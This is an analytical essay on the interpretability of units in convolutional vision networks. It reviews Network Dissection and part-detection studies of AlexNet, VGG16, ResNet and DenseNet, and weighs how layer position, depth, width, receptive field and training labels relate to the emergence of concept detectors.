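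A test limited to parts is biased against early layers. A first-layer unit that responded only to red would be easy to interpret, but it would fail as a detector for almost all of the 105 parts.

### From colours and textures to objects

The human descriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected in 2017 for a scene-trained AlexNet have no such restriction. Sorted by type, they show what the interpretable units in each layer respond to:

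| Layer | Interpretable units | Share | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 59% | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 49% | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 64% | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 67% | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 76% | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

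The share of interpretable units is higher in the fifth layer than in the first, although it dips in the second. What the units respond to changes much more. Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer but only 35 of 194 in the fifth. Object units rise from 2 per cent of the first layer to 45 per cent of the fifth. Their number falls slightly between the fourth and fifth layers, but only because the fifth has fewer units overall.

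The early object counts are probably too high. Each first-layer unit receives input from too small a part of the image to distinguish an object, so the two object names in that layer presumably describe what happened to be in the images that activated those units most. Raters accepted those names only half the time, compared with 68 per cent of object descriptions in the second layer and 90 per cent in the fifth. This suggests that the real increase in object units is steeper than the table shows.

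An earlier experiment found even less difference between layers in the overall share of interpretable units. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues studied two AlexNets, one trained on objects and one on scenes. They showed workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the images. The themes again changed from simple elements and colours in the early layers to objects and scenes in the later ones.

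Part units do not increase with depth as steadily as object units. People identified 13, 17 and 16 part units in the last three layers of the scene-trained AlexNet. The AP test of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, a quite different method, also produced a nearly flat profile over these layers for an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the object-trained AlexNet of 2014, part units were most common around the fourth layer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar pattern for a VGG16 trained on scenes, using a version of Network Dissection in which a segmentation program supplies the outlines. Two layers before the last convolutional layer, the units match 25 kinds of part and 28 kinds of object, and in the last one they match 22 kinds of part and 51 kinds of object. Both layers have 512 units, so width cannot account for the difference.

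Recent work on other network designs finds the same general shift, though mostly by inspecting examples. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) generated images that strongly activate the channels of MobileNet. The images for early channels showed edges, gradients and fine textures, while those for late channels showed fur, eyes and shapes resembling animals or plants. *FaCT* (2025) examined concepts in a 121-layer DenseNet. Its method learns these concepts from a layer, and a concept need not correspond to one unit. The examples from early layers include red dots, curves and tiles, but also small animal legs. Those from late layers include baby faces and shorelines, as well as a plain red surface.

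Simple concepts therefore remain in late layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reviews an information-theoretic study of concept complexity in convolutional networks that offers a possible reason. The study found that complex concepts build up towards the output, while shortcuts between layers keep simple ones available throughout. DenseNet has many such shortcuts, so we would expect its last layers to contain both simple and complex concepts. The counts show the reverse of the review's one-line summary of Network Dissection, which is that earlier layers extract concepts related to objects.

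### Whether late units are easier to recognise

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures how easily people can recognise what a unit responds to. Participants see images that activate the unit strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The interpretability score is the share of correct choices. A unit for red can score as well as a unit for dogs, so early layers do not score lower simply because they respond to simple things.

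In most of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, a layer's relative position poorly predicted its average score. The two exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer (which is not convolutional), both trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions. In these two, later layers scored clearly higher. The correlation between position and score was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training on very large collections may benefit late layers but harm early ones. But CLIP training uses captions as well as more images, so either could explain the difference.

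The lack of a trend in the other seven is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers tested 84 units per model, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. In a 201-layer DenseNet, most sampled layers can have contributed only one unit, so their averages are very noisy. The researchers also left out the first convolutional layers, because people can interpret those filters directly. In AlexNet, the first convolutional layer has the largest share of colour units.

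People can also answer correctly without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about it. People still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could apparently rule out one image by working out what the unit does not respond to. If this advantage varies between layers as it does between models, it could hide a real trend or create a false one.

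Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) did find a pattern in a much larger sample of more than 70 million units from 835 models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they replaced the human participants with a program that compares the images by similarity. Average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and then drop in the last tenth. The early dip resembles the one in AlexNet's second layer, but the tests are so different that the resemblance is only suggestive.

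For convolutional and linear layers together, the correlation between position and score was 0.85. It was calculated from the averages of 30 groups of layers, so it is weak evidence about any single layer. The averages also differ only modestly, from roughly 0.78 to 0.9. Wider layers scored higher too, and later layers are often wider, so width may explain some of the apparent effect of position. A trend of this size could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 84 units, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

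The program's accuracy may vary by layer. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tested an older similarity measure against human answers for a ResNet-50. The measure matched those answers reasonably well in the first two of four groups of layers but not in the later ones, so the researchers limited the rest of their analysis to the first group. The newer program uses a better measure, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units. But this figure pools units from all layers, so it doesn't show whether the program is as accurate in late layers as in early ones.

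A late layer may score high without having object detectors. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and declined afterwards. Late layers gained the most in that first epoch, while early layers did not improve. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Examples of units whose scores fell sharply fit this account.

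### Why objects come late

The shift towards objects could come from larger receptive fields, the combination of simpler features, or closeness to the output. All three increase together from the first layer of an ordinary classifier to the last, so comparing its layers cannot separate their effects.

Receptive field size limits what a unit can detect. The large improvement for people's heads in the third layer is consistent with this, since the measured field grows from 37 pixels wide after the second layer to about 52 after the third. But field size does not determine which concepts a unit learns. Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 that the measured fields of their two AlexNets were almost identical, at 70 and 72 pixels after the fifth layer, although the scene-trained network had more object units and the object-trained one more part units. A unit with a large field also need not respond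 to something large. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced the method used to finetune AlexNet for detection, describes units whose theoretical fields cover most of the image, some of which respond to human faces and others to text.

The second explanation is that each layer combines the features below it, so later layers can represent more complex things. Zhou and colleagues used this in 2017 to explain why higher layers have more object and scene detectors. Testing it separately from receptive field size would require adding layers with filters one pixel wide, which give the network another step to combine features without widening the receptive field. If object units then became more common, a wider receptive field could not be the cause. None of the layer studies described here includes this comparison.

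The third block of VGG16 detects parts less well than AlexNet's third layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that part detectors can form later in VGG16 because many layers follow that block. However, the receptive field at the end of the block is only 40 pixels wide, compared with 99 in AlexNet's third layer, so receptive field size could explain the result just as well.

Closeness to the output might matter because the last layers supply the information the classifier uses. Another result from the 2014 study supports this. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through both AlexNets and collected the 100 images with the highest total activation in each layer. At the second layer, object photographs made up 55 per cent of these images in the object-trained network and 47 per cent in the scene-trained one. At the second fully connected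 layer, the figures were 78 and 24 per cent. Early layers thus respond to much the same images whatever the training task, while late layers respond most strongly to the kind of image the network was trained on.

An image generator works in the opposite direction, turning random numbers into a picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied Network Dissection to a generator with 15 convolutional layers that produces kitchen scenes. The fifth layer matched the most kinds of objects and parts, with 19 object units and 41 part units. The first layers, which are furthest from the picture, and the last layers, which are nearest to it, matched fewer. Being close to the output is therefore not enough to produce object units when the output consists of pixels, and neither is being far from the pixels.

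The generator learned without labels, so this result doesn't show whether closeness to a label matters in a classifier. Training an AlexNet with its classifier attached to the third convolutional layer would test this more directly. If closeness to the label matters, that layer should have more object units than the third layer of an ordinary AlexNet, even though both layers have the same receptive field and the same number of layers below them.

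## AlexNet and VGG16 with and without detection training

Testing whether a deeper network, or one trained on richer labels, has more interpretable units overall requires comparing different networks, not just layers within one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues varied both depth and supervision by running their part-detection test on four versions of AlexNet and two of VGG16. They compared the mean AP that the best combinations of units reached over 105 object parts.

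One AlexNet and one VGG16 had learned only from ImageNet's image labels. Another of each had gone through detection finetuning after ImageNet training, using crops from PASCAL VOC 2012 to learn 20 kinds of object and a background class. A third AlexNet had the same detection training from scratch, which means that it started from random weights instead of a trained classifier. The fourth had learned 205 scene categories from Places. The researchers left out AlexNet's first two layers, whose units match parts poorly, and obtained these scores for the rest:

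| Network | Training | Third layer or block | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image labels, then detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | Image labels | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Scene labels | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Detection from scratch | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG16 | Image labels, then detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | Image labels | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

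In the VGG16 rows, each score belongs to the last layer of a block, which is the seventh, tenth or thirteenth convolutional layer.

The published comparison gives only these averages, not the number of parts that exceed 30 AP in each network, so a gain of two points could come from many small improvements or a few large ones. The human naming test covered only the finetuned AlexNet. Gonzalez-Garcia (2017) reports in *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* that 131 of the 256 units in that network's fifth layer matched a part of at least one kind of object, but there is no such figure for the other five networks.

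### Depth helps only after finetuning

Four of the networks form a two-by-two comparison, since both designs appear with and without detection finetuning. At the last convolutional layer, they compare as follows:

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | Difference between designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels only | 23.2 | 22.1 | −1.1 |
| With detection finetuning | 24.2 | 26.1 | +1.9 |
| Gain from finetuning | +1.0 | +4.0 | |

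The deeper network, VGG16, scores 1.9 points higher than AlexNet with finetuning and 1.1 points lower without it. Finetuning adds 4.0 points in VGG16 and 1.0 point in AlexNet. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. If the two effects simply added up, the finetuned VGG16 would score 24.2 + 22.1 − 23.2 = 23.1, which is 3.0 points below its actual score of 26.1.

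Depth therefore helped parts emerge only in the networks finetuned for detection. Among the networks trained only for classification, VGG16 did slightly worse than the shallower AlexNet. VGG16 leads by 0.4 points on average over both kinds of training, but this figure doesn't represent the difference within either pair.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered whether greater depth or better performance explained why the finetuned VGG16 scored higher than the finetuned AlexNet. To separate the two, they tested a VGG16 trained only on image labels, which has the same depth as the finetuned VGG16 but lacks the performance gained from finetuning. Its last two blocks scored about the same as the corresponding layers of the AlexNet trained only on image labels, so they concluded that better performance was responsible. They added that part emergence still correlates with depth, because better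 networks tend to be deeper.

The test shows that VGG16's extra layers are not enough by themselves to produce better part detectors. The conclusion about performance is less secure. Of the two networks trained on image labels, VGG16 classifies ImageNet photographs better than AlexNet but has the lower part score. Performance can therefore explain the results only if it means skill at recognising PASCAL objects in crops. Only the finetuned networks were trained to do this, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of performance from the effect of finetuning.

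One way to separate them would be to stop finetuning VGG16 once it detects objects as well as the finetuned AlexNet. If VGG16 still scored higher on parts, better object detection could not be the reason. If its lead disappeared, the researchers' explanation would be much stronger.

VGG16's last layer is also twice as wide as AlexNet's, which gave the genetic algorithm twice as many units to choose from. The widths are the same with and without finetuning, so a fixed advantage from width could not produce the interaction. The extra units make VGG16's lower score under image labels more surprising. But a wider layer also has far more possible combinations of units, so the search may have ended further from the best one in VGG16.

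### What finetuning changes besides the labels

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had expected training with bounding boxes to help object parts emerge in the network. The finetuned AlexNet's higher fifth-layer score is consistent with this, and they infer that parts become more important when a network learns to detect objects. They also note that the benefit appears in the higher layers, close to the final classification step.

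The layer scores support the second point better than the first. Finetuning changes AlexNet's scores by −0.9 in the third layer, −0.4 in the fourth and +1.0 in the fifth. In VGG16, the changes are +0.5, +1.9 and +4.0. The changes become more positive towards the output in both networks. However, if AlexNet's loss in the third layer is too small to need an explanation, its similarly sized gain in the fifth probably shouldn't count as evidence about boxes.

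Scores for individual parts, which the study's 2016 preprint lists for both AlexNets, vary much more than these averages. With finetuning, the AP of the best fifth-layer combination rose from 36.7 to 44.7 for the front of a car and from 51.6 to 59.1 for a cat's head. It fell from 31.1 to 24.4 for the stern of an aeroplane and from 10.7 to 4.6 for a bicycle saddle. No aeroplane part scored higher in the finetuned network. The average gain of one point combines these larger gains and losses, so a different selection of objects could change its size or even its sign.

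The test conditions also favour the finetuned networks. The test photographs are among those used for finetuning, and all 16 kinds of object in the test are among the 20 that the finetuned networks learned to detect. The researchers also prepared the test crops as in detection training, with a little background around each object. Networks trained only on ImageNet or Places had not been trained on such crops.

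These favourable conditions suited the study's main question, but they are a problem for comparing supervision levels because they apply to only some of the networks. VGG16 may also benefit more than AlexNet from being tested on familiar photographs, since a larger network can often fit a small training collection more closely. Some of its four-point gain could therefore be specific to those images. Testing all the networks on photographs that none of them had trained on would show whether the gain remains.

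Even then, finetuning would differ from image-label training by adding new photographs and concentrating on 20 kinds of object, as well as by using boxes. To isolate the effect of the boxes, researchers could finetune a second copy of each network on the same PASCAL photographs with labels for the whole image. Any advantage that remained for the copy trained with boxes would then come from the boxes and the crops they make possible.

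### A change of verdict

When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues released their preprint in July 2016, they drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that supervision and network depth "do not seem to significantly affect the emergence of parts". The preprint covered three networks, whose last layers scored 26.2 for AlexNet with image labels, 27.2 for AlexNet with detection finetuning and 28.8 for VGG16 with detection finetuning. The published paper repeats both comparisons with the finetuned AlexNet, with almost the same gaps:

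| | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parts tested | 123 | 105 |
| Networks compared | 3 | 6 |
| Lead of finetuned AlexNet over AlexNet with image labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lead of finetuned VGG16 over finetuned AlexNet | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Conclusion about finetuning | The two perform about the same | Parts emerge more with finetuning |
| Conclusion about depth | Extra layers do not encourage part detectors | Parts emerge more in the deeper network |

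One version thus treats a gap of 1.0 points as no real difference, while the other treats it as meaningful. Neither states how large a gap must be to matter.

The averages in the preprint and the published version are not comparable. The published averages are lower, although the researchers had removed very small parts and parts with few examples, many of which had scores near zero. Removing them should raise the average, so the method of averaging probably changed as well. For the best single units in the first layer, the preprint gives a mean of 12.5. Averaging its scores for individual parts within each kind of object, and then across the 16 kinds, produces this figure, whereas a plain average over all 123 parts is about 7.8. The first method gives the television screen, the only television part in the list, as much weight as all 13 parts of a person together. The screen had one of the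 highest scores in the study, at 84.9 AP in the fifth layer.

The three added networks justify part of the new verdict. The scene-trained AlexNet scores 5.1 points below the AlexNet with image labels, a much larger gap than any in the preprint, which is now a reason to think that the training task matters. The AlexNet trained from scratch also scores low, but it differs from the others in several respects. The only added network that bears on depth, the VGG16 with image labels, points the other way, because it scores lower than the AlexNet trained on the same labels.

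The published paper's discussion of VGG16 accordingly credits performance. However, its introduction also says that part emergence increases with layer position, "especially when using deeper architectures such as VGG16". This correctly describes how steeply VGG16's scores rise from block to block, but it is easy to misread as a claim that deeper networks end up with better part detectors. A reader who relied on the preprint's abstract would get the opposite impression, even though the measurements hardly changed.

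### One trained network for each condition

Training the same design twice on the same data produces two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Each score in the comparison comes from a single trained network, so the experiment does not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

It is still possible to work out how small this variation would have to be for a gap to stand out. Let s be the standard deviation of a network's mean AP over repeated training runs. If runs are independent and s is the same for every network, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of √2 · s, or about 1.4s. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is 2s. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be at least twice its standard deviation, which sets these limits on s:

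| Comparison at the last layer | Size in points | Largest s at which it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, in AlexNet | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Depth, with image labels | −1.1 | 0.39 |
| Depth, with finetuning | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Interaction of depth and finetuning | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Finetuning, in VGG16 | 4.0 | 1.41 |
| Image labels over scene labels, in AlexNet | 5.1 | 1.80 |

If scores typically vary by one point between runs, only the last two comparisons stand out, and the effects of depth could be random variation in training. But this calculation is rough, because a finetuned network inherits much from the classifier it started from, and comparing the two cancels out some of the random variation. This may not apply to AlexNet, because the researchers took the finetuned network and the classifier from two different public releases.

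The study measures random variation only in the genetic algorithm. Over ten searches for car wheels, the average AP was 39.42, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The number of units chosen varied more, averaging 16 with a standard deviation of 2.7, so different combinations of units can detect wheels equally well. All ten searches used the same trained network, so they do not measure variation between training runs, and the standard deviation of 0.03 does not show that a gap of 1.0 is reliable.

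### Training on boxes from scratch

The AlexNet trained from scratch learned from bounding boxes without any earlier training on image labels. Its fifth layer scored 18.2, compared with 23.2 for the network trained only on image labels and 24.2 for the one trained on image labels and then on detection. The five-point gap between the first two networks suggests that richer labels alone are not enough to produce part detectors.

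Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the low score to the size of PASCAL VOC 2012, which is too small to train such a large network well. Engineers normally start from an ImageNet classifier for this reason. The explanation is plausible, but the network trained from scratch also learned only 20 categories instead of 1,000. A network that has to distinguish many kinds of animal and vehicle may need more kinds of detector than one that only has to tell a cow from a bus. The result therefore shows that boxes on a small dataset did not make up for the loss of a large and varied one, but it does not show that boxes are less useful than image labels.

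For a fairer comparison, researchers could train one AlexNet from scratch on PASCAL boxes and another on the same photographs with image labels only. Alternatively, they could reduce ImageNet to the size of PASCAL VOC and see how far the score of 23.2 falls. If it fell to about 18, the amount of data would be enough to explain the poor result.

The finetuned AlexNet scores one point higher than the ImageNet classifier without detection training and six points higher than the network trained for detection from scratch. Most of its ability to detect parts was thus available without any bounding boxes. The researchers similarly observe that a network trained for whole-image classification already tends to learn parts.

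Zero is a poor baseline for all of these scores. The regressor can exploit the standard layout of the crops, so even the first layer of the finetuned AlexNet reached 9.6, although its units receive input from only 11 by 11 pixels. An AlexNet with random weights would be a better baseline for the score of 18.2, but the comparison does not include one.

### The late rise in VGG16

VGG16 starts well below AlexNet and overtakes it only at the end. In the finetuned networks, the scores rise from 12.9 to 26.1 in VGG16 and from 19.1 to 24.2 in AlexNet. Relative position does little to explain VGG16's low start, because its third block ends 54 per cent of the way through its convolutional layers (7 of 13), close to the 60 per cent for AlexNet's third layer (3 of 5).

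If the layers of both networks are instead arranged by the width of their theoretical receptive fields, much of the difference between the two designs disappears. The widths here follow from the receptive-field formula and do not include the pooling step after each layer:

| Layer | Field in pixels | With detection finetuning | With image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, third block | 40 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
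| AlexNet, second layer | 51 | 14.4 | not reported |
| VGG16, fourth block | 92 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| AlexNet, third layer | 99 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| AlexNet, fourth layer | 131 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | 163 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
| VGG16, fifth block | 196 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

Across the layers of both networks, the score rises with the width of the receptive field, with one exception in each column. The tenth convolutional layer of VGG16 performs much like AlexNet's third or fourth. This is consistent with the idea that units detect parts once they receive input from a large enough area, which would also help explain the low score of VGG16's third block. The pattern does not prove this idea, because later layers have wider fields in both networks, and the effective fields may differ from the theoretical ones.

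The pattern also affects the main comparison of depth. VGG16's last layer has a field of 196 pixels and AlexNet's has one of 163, so field size could explain part of VGG16's 1.9-point lead after finetuning. But when both networks are trained on image labels, VGG16 scores lower despite its wider field. Neither field size nor the number of layers can therefore fully explain its lead after finetuning.

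Comparing other layers would also change the conclusion about depth. The finetuned VGG16 is 6.2 points behind AlexNet at the third layer or block and 0.4 points ahead at the fourth. The last convolutional layer is a reasonable choice because it supplies the classifier, but conclusions about depth apply only to the layers compared.

### The flat profile of the scene-trained network

The scene-trained AlexNet is the only network whose scores barely change between layers, at 17.5, 17.6 and 18.1. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had expected scene labels to produce weak part detectors, and they suggest that the scores stay flat because parts matter less for recognising scenes.

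The scene-trained network scores almost the same as the AlexNet trained from scratch, but their scores change differently across layers. The network trained from scratch starts at 14.5 and improves in each layer. The scene-trained network starts only 2.5 points behind the AlexNet trained with image labels, but the gap grows to 3.9 and then 5.1 points as that AlexNet improves. Lack of data is an unlikely cause, because Places is larger than ImageNet. The widening gap fits the earlier finding that late layers differ more between training tasks than early ones do. It also suggests that the scene-trained network's later layers specialise in something other than parts. Scene-trained networks do well when researchers count detectors for whole objects.

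The format of the test may explain some of the gap. In a photograph of a street, a car is usually small and its wheels cover only a few pixels, but in the test the same car fills the whole image. A filter has a fixed size, so a unit that responds to wheels at the scale common in scenes may not respond to the much larger wheels in the test. ImageNet photographs usually focus on one object, which makes them more similar to the test crops. Repeating the test on crops reduced to the scale at which objects appear in Places would show whether the scene-trained network lacks part detectors or has them at a different scale.

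## Concept detectors counted across architectures

The part-detection experiments compared AlexNet with only one deeper design, whereas Network Dissection has been applied to five designs. This method counts how many of the 1,197 concepts in Broden have a matching unit. Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of four networks and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Both papers conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable, although Zhou and colleagues add that the structure of the layers also differs.

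For this conclusion to hold, the ranking has to follow the number of layers, and the count has to be a fair measure for layers of very different sizes. The five networks compare as follows:

| Network | Layers | Units in last layer | Recognition error | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 4.4% | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | not given | 2 |
| VGG16 | 16 | 512 | 8.5% | 3 |
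| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 7.8% | 4 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 15.3% | 5 |

The widths are those of the standard designs. They are consistent with the project page of Bau and colleagues, which shows ResNet unit 2001, GoogLeNet unit 626 and VGG16 unit 491. The error rates come from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the slides of a workshop talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues.

### Does the ranking follow depth?

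Among the five networks, the deeper network ranks higher in eight of the ten pairs. The exceptions are GoogLeNet, which has six more layers than VGG16 but ranks below it, and DenseNet-161, which has nine more than ResNet-152 but ranks below it. If the ranking had nothing to do with depth, 14 of the 120 possible orders, or about 12 per cent, would still match depth at least this well. The networks in each exception are fairly close in depth, so the ranking is compatible with a rough trend, but five networks are too few to establish one.

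A bigger problem is that the five networks fall in the same order whether they are sorted by number of layers or by the width of the last layer, so width predicts the ranking as well as depth does, with the same two exceptions. Sorting the four networks that have a published recognition error by that error also gives the same order as depth. The ranking alone cannot show whether extra layers, wider layers or better recognition increase the number of detectors.

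### GoogLeNet's last layer

GoogLeNet's low rank may partly reflect the choice of layer. For five kinds of object, Bau and colleagues show the units with the highest IoU in three networks trained on scenes. These are the scores of the best unit for each object:

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
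| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

GoogLeNet's best unit scores higher than VGG16's for every object except dogs, where the two are almost equal. The page shows two units per object, and seven of GoogLeNet's ten come from its third-to-last block. Nine of VGG16's ten units and all of ResNet's come from the last layer or block. Comparing only last layers therefore leaves out many of GoogLeNet's best object detectors.

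The size of the activation maps may be one reason. In the standard design, GoogLeNet's last maps are 7 by 7, while those of the earlier block, like VGG16's last maps, are 14 by 14. A coarser map gives a vaguer outline when enlarged, and probably a lower IoU. Map size alone cannot determine the ranking, because ResNet's last maps are also 7 by 7 and it still ranks highest. Five objects are also a small sample, and a wider layer is more likely to contain one very good unit.

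### What the counts contain

The two papers give the full counts only as bar charts, but the workshop slides print numbers for AlexNet and ResNet. They cover objects only, leaving out parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The shares and ratios below follow from the printed counts and the standard widths:

| Network and training set | Units that match an object | Share of all units | Different objects matched | Different objects per 100 units | Matching units per object |
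|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 32% | 40 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 774 | 38% | 84 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 19% | 21 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 858 | 42% | 75 | 3.7 | 11.4 |

Trained on either dataset, ResNet matches at least twice as many different objects as AlexNet, and a larger share of its units match some object. But ResNet has eight times as many units, and most of its matching units repeat an object that another unit already covers. AlexNet therefore matches more different objects per 100 units.

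Objects with many matching ResNet units have, on average, hardly better detectors than objects with few. Across objects, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of matching units and their average IoU.

### Count against ratio

Zhou and colleagues found that VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to units among the five designs. They still used the number of unique detectors as their main measure because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts, but they note that it might favour large networks.

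An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose one layer has 200 units and another has 2,000, and 40 per cent of the units in each match a concept. Each matching unit is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts. If m units match and there are C concepts, the expected number of different concepts is:

D = C · [1 − (1 − 1/C)ᵐ]

The small layer has 80 matching units, which cover about 55 concepts. The large layer has 800, which cover practically all 100. The ratio of concepts covered to total units is 28 per cent in the small layer and 5 per cent in the large one. Yet a unit picked at random is equally likely to be interpretable in either layer. Widening a layer raises the count of concepts but lowers the ratio, because the added units increasingly match concepts that others already cover.

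In results released by MIT CSAIL, 99 of the 256 fifth-layer units in a scene-trained AlexNet match 61 different concepts of all types, a ratio of concepts to units of about 0.24. To equal that ratio, a layer with 2,048 units would have to match about 490 different concepts, or 41 per cent of the concepts in Broden. A low ratio for ResNet is therefore not good evidence that its units are hard to interpret.

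At an early stage of training, MIT CSAIL found 88 units in the same AlexNet that matched a concept, but only 29 different concepts among them. By the late stage, the number of concepts had more than doubled, while the share of matching units had risen only from 34 to 39 per cent. The number of concepts is more useful for judging what a layer can represent, and the share of matching units for predicting whether a randomly chosen unit will have a label.

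### Comparing equal numbers of units

A fairer comparison would draw 256 units at random from ResNet's last layer, count the different concepts they match, and average the counts over many draws. Ecologists use much the same method to compare the number of species in samples of unequal size.

The published counts give approximate limits for the result. Each of ResNet's 2,048 units has a one-in-eight chance of being in the sample, so an object with n matching units has about a (7/8)ⁿ chance of being missed. If the 774 matching units of the Places network were spread evenly over its 84 objects, each object would have about 9.2 units and a 29 per cent chance of being missed. The sample would then contain units matching about 59 objects, compared with 40 in AlexNet.

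An uneven spread lowers this figure. In the most extreme case, 83 objects have one unit each and the remaining object has 691, so the sample matches only about 11 objects. For the ImageNet networks, the limits for ResNet are about 10 and 59, compared with AlexNet's 21. AlexNet's counts lie between the limits in both cases, so the printed totals do not show which network matches more objects for the same number of units. The number of units for each object would show this, and *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the same method, plots these numbers for both networks.

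Even this comparison would not show what a narrower ResNet would learn. A network trained with only 256 units in its last layer might use them to cover more concepts than a random sample from a wide layer does.

### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested width more directly by training a wider AlexNet on Places365. They increased the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to its average. The network computed its class scores from the 768 averages.

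The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but its fifth layer had many more unique detectors and many more matching units in total. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with three times as many units in every convolutional layer except the first. It was about half a point more accurate than the standard network, and its other widened layers also had more unique detectors.

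These networks have no more convolutional layers than the standard AlexNet, and fewer layers overall. The number of unique detectors can therefore rise considerably without greater depth or much change in accuracy. But the experiment changed the end of the network as well as its width. With global average pooling, each unit contributes to the class scores through a single number, which may encourage different units to form than a fully connected layer would. Neither paper reports a network with the new ending and the original 256 units, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

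Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. Another possibility is that the added units match concepts the layer already covers. If the total number of matching units kept rising while the number of concepts stayed the same, the added units would be interpretable but redundant.

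The AlexNet version with 2,048 units is especially useful for the question of depth because its last layer is as wide as ResNet-152's. If ResNet still matched many more concepts after training on the same scenes, width could not explain the difference. Neither paper reports this version's concept count, but the levelling-off suggests that widening AlexNet has limited benefits. Part of ResNet's lead may well come from something else, possibly its extra layers, its shortcuts or its higher accuracy.

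### Training settings and repeated runs

Other experiments kept AlexNet's size the same and changed how it learned. The baseline was an AlexNet trained on Places205, and each variant changed one aspect of its training:

| Variant | Accuracy | Effect on the fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats with new random weights | about 50.0% each | Similar numbers of unique detectors and matching units |
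| No dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Significantly fewer detectors |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here in the fully connected layers. Removing it changed which concepts the convolutional units matched, even though the design of the convolutional layers stayed the same. The total number of detectors across all concept types may not show such a change, because additional texture detectors can offset a loss of object detectors.

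Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations so that their average and spread stay similar from one batch of training images to the next. It slightly improved accuracy but reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which would have much the same effect as the random rotations that destroyed most detectors in their earlier test. The experiment does not test this explanation. The rescaling acts on each unit separately, so any rotation would have to come from changes in the weights during training.

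Batch normalisation was found to reduce the number of unique detectors, yet it is a standard part of ResNet and DenseNet, which have the most. Either it has a different effect in those designs, or another feature of them more than makes up for the loss. Training ResNet without batch normalisation would help to show which, but very deep networks are difficult to train that way.

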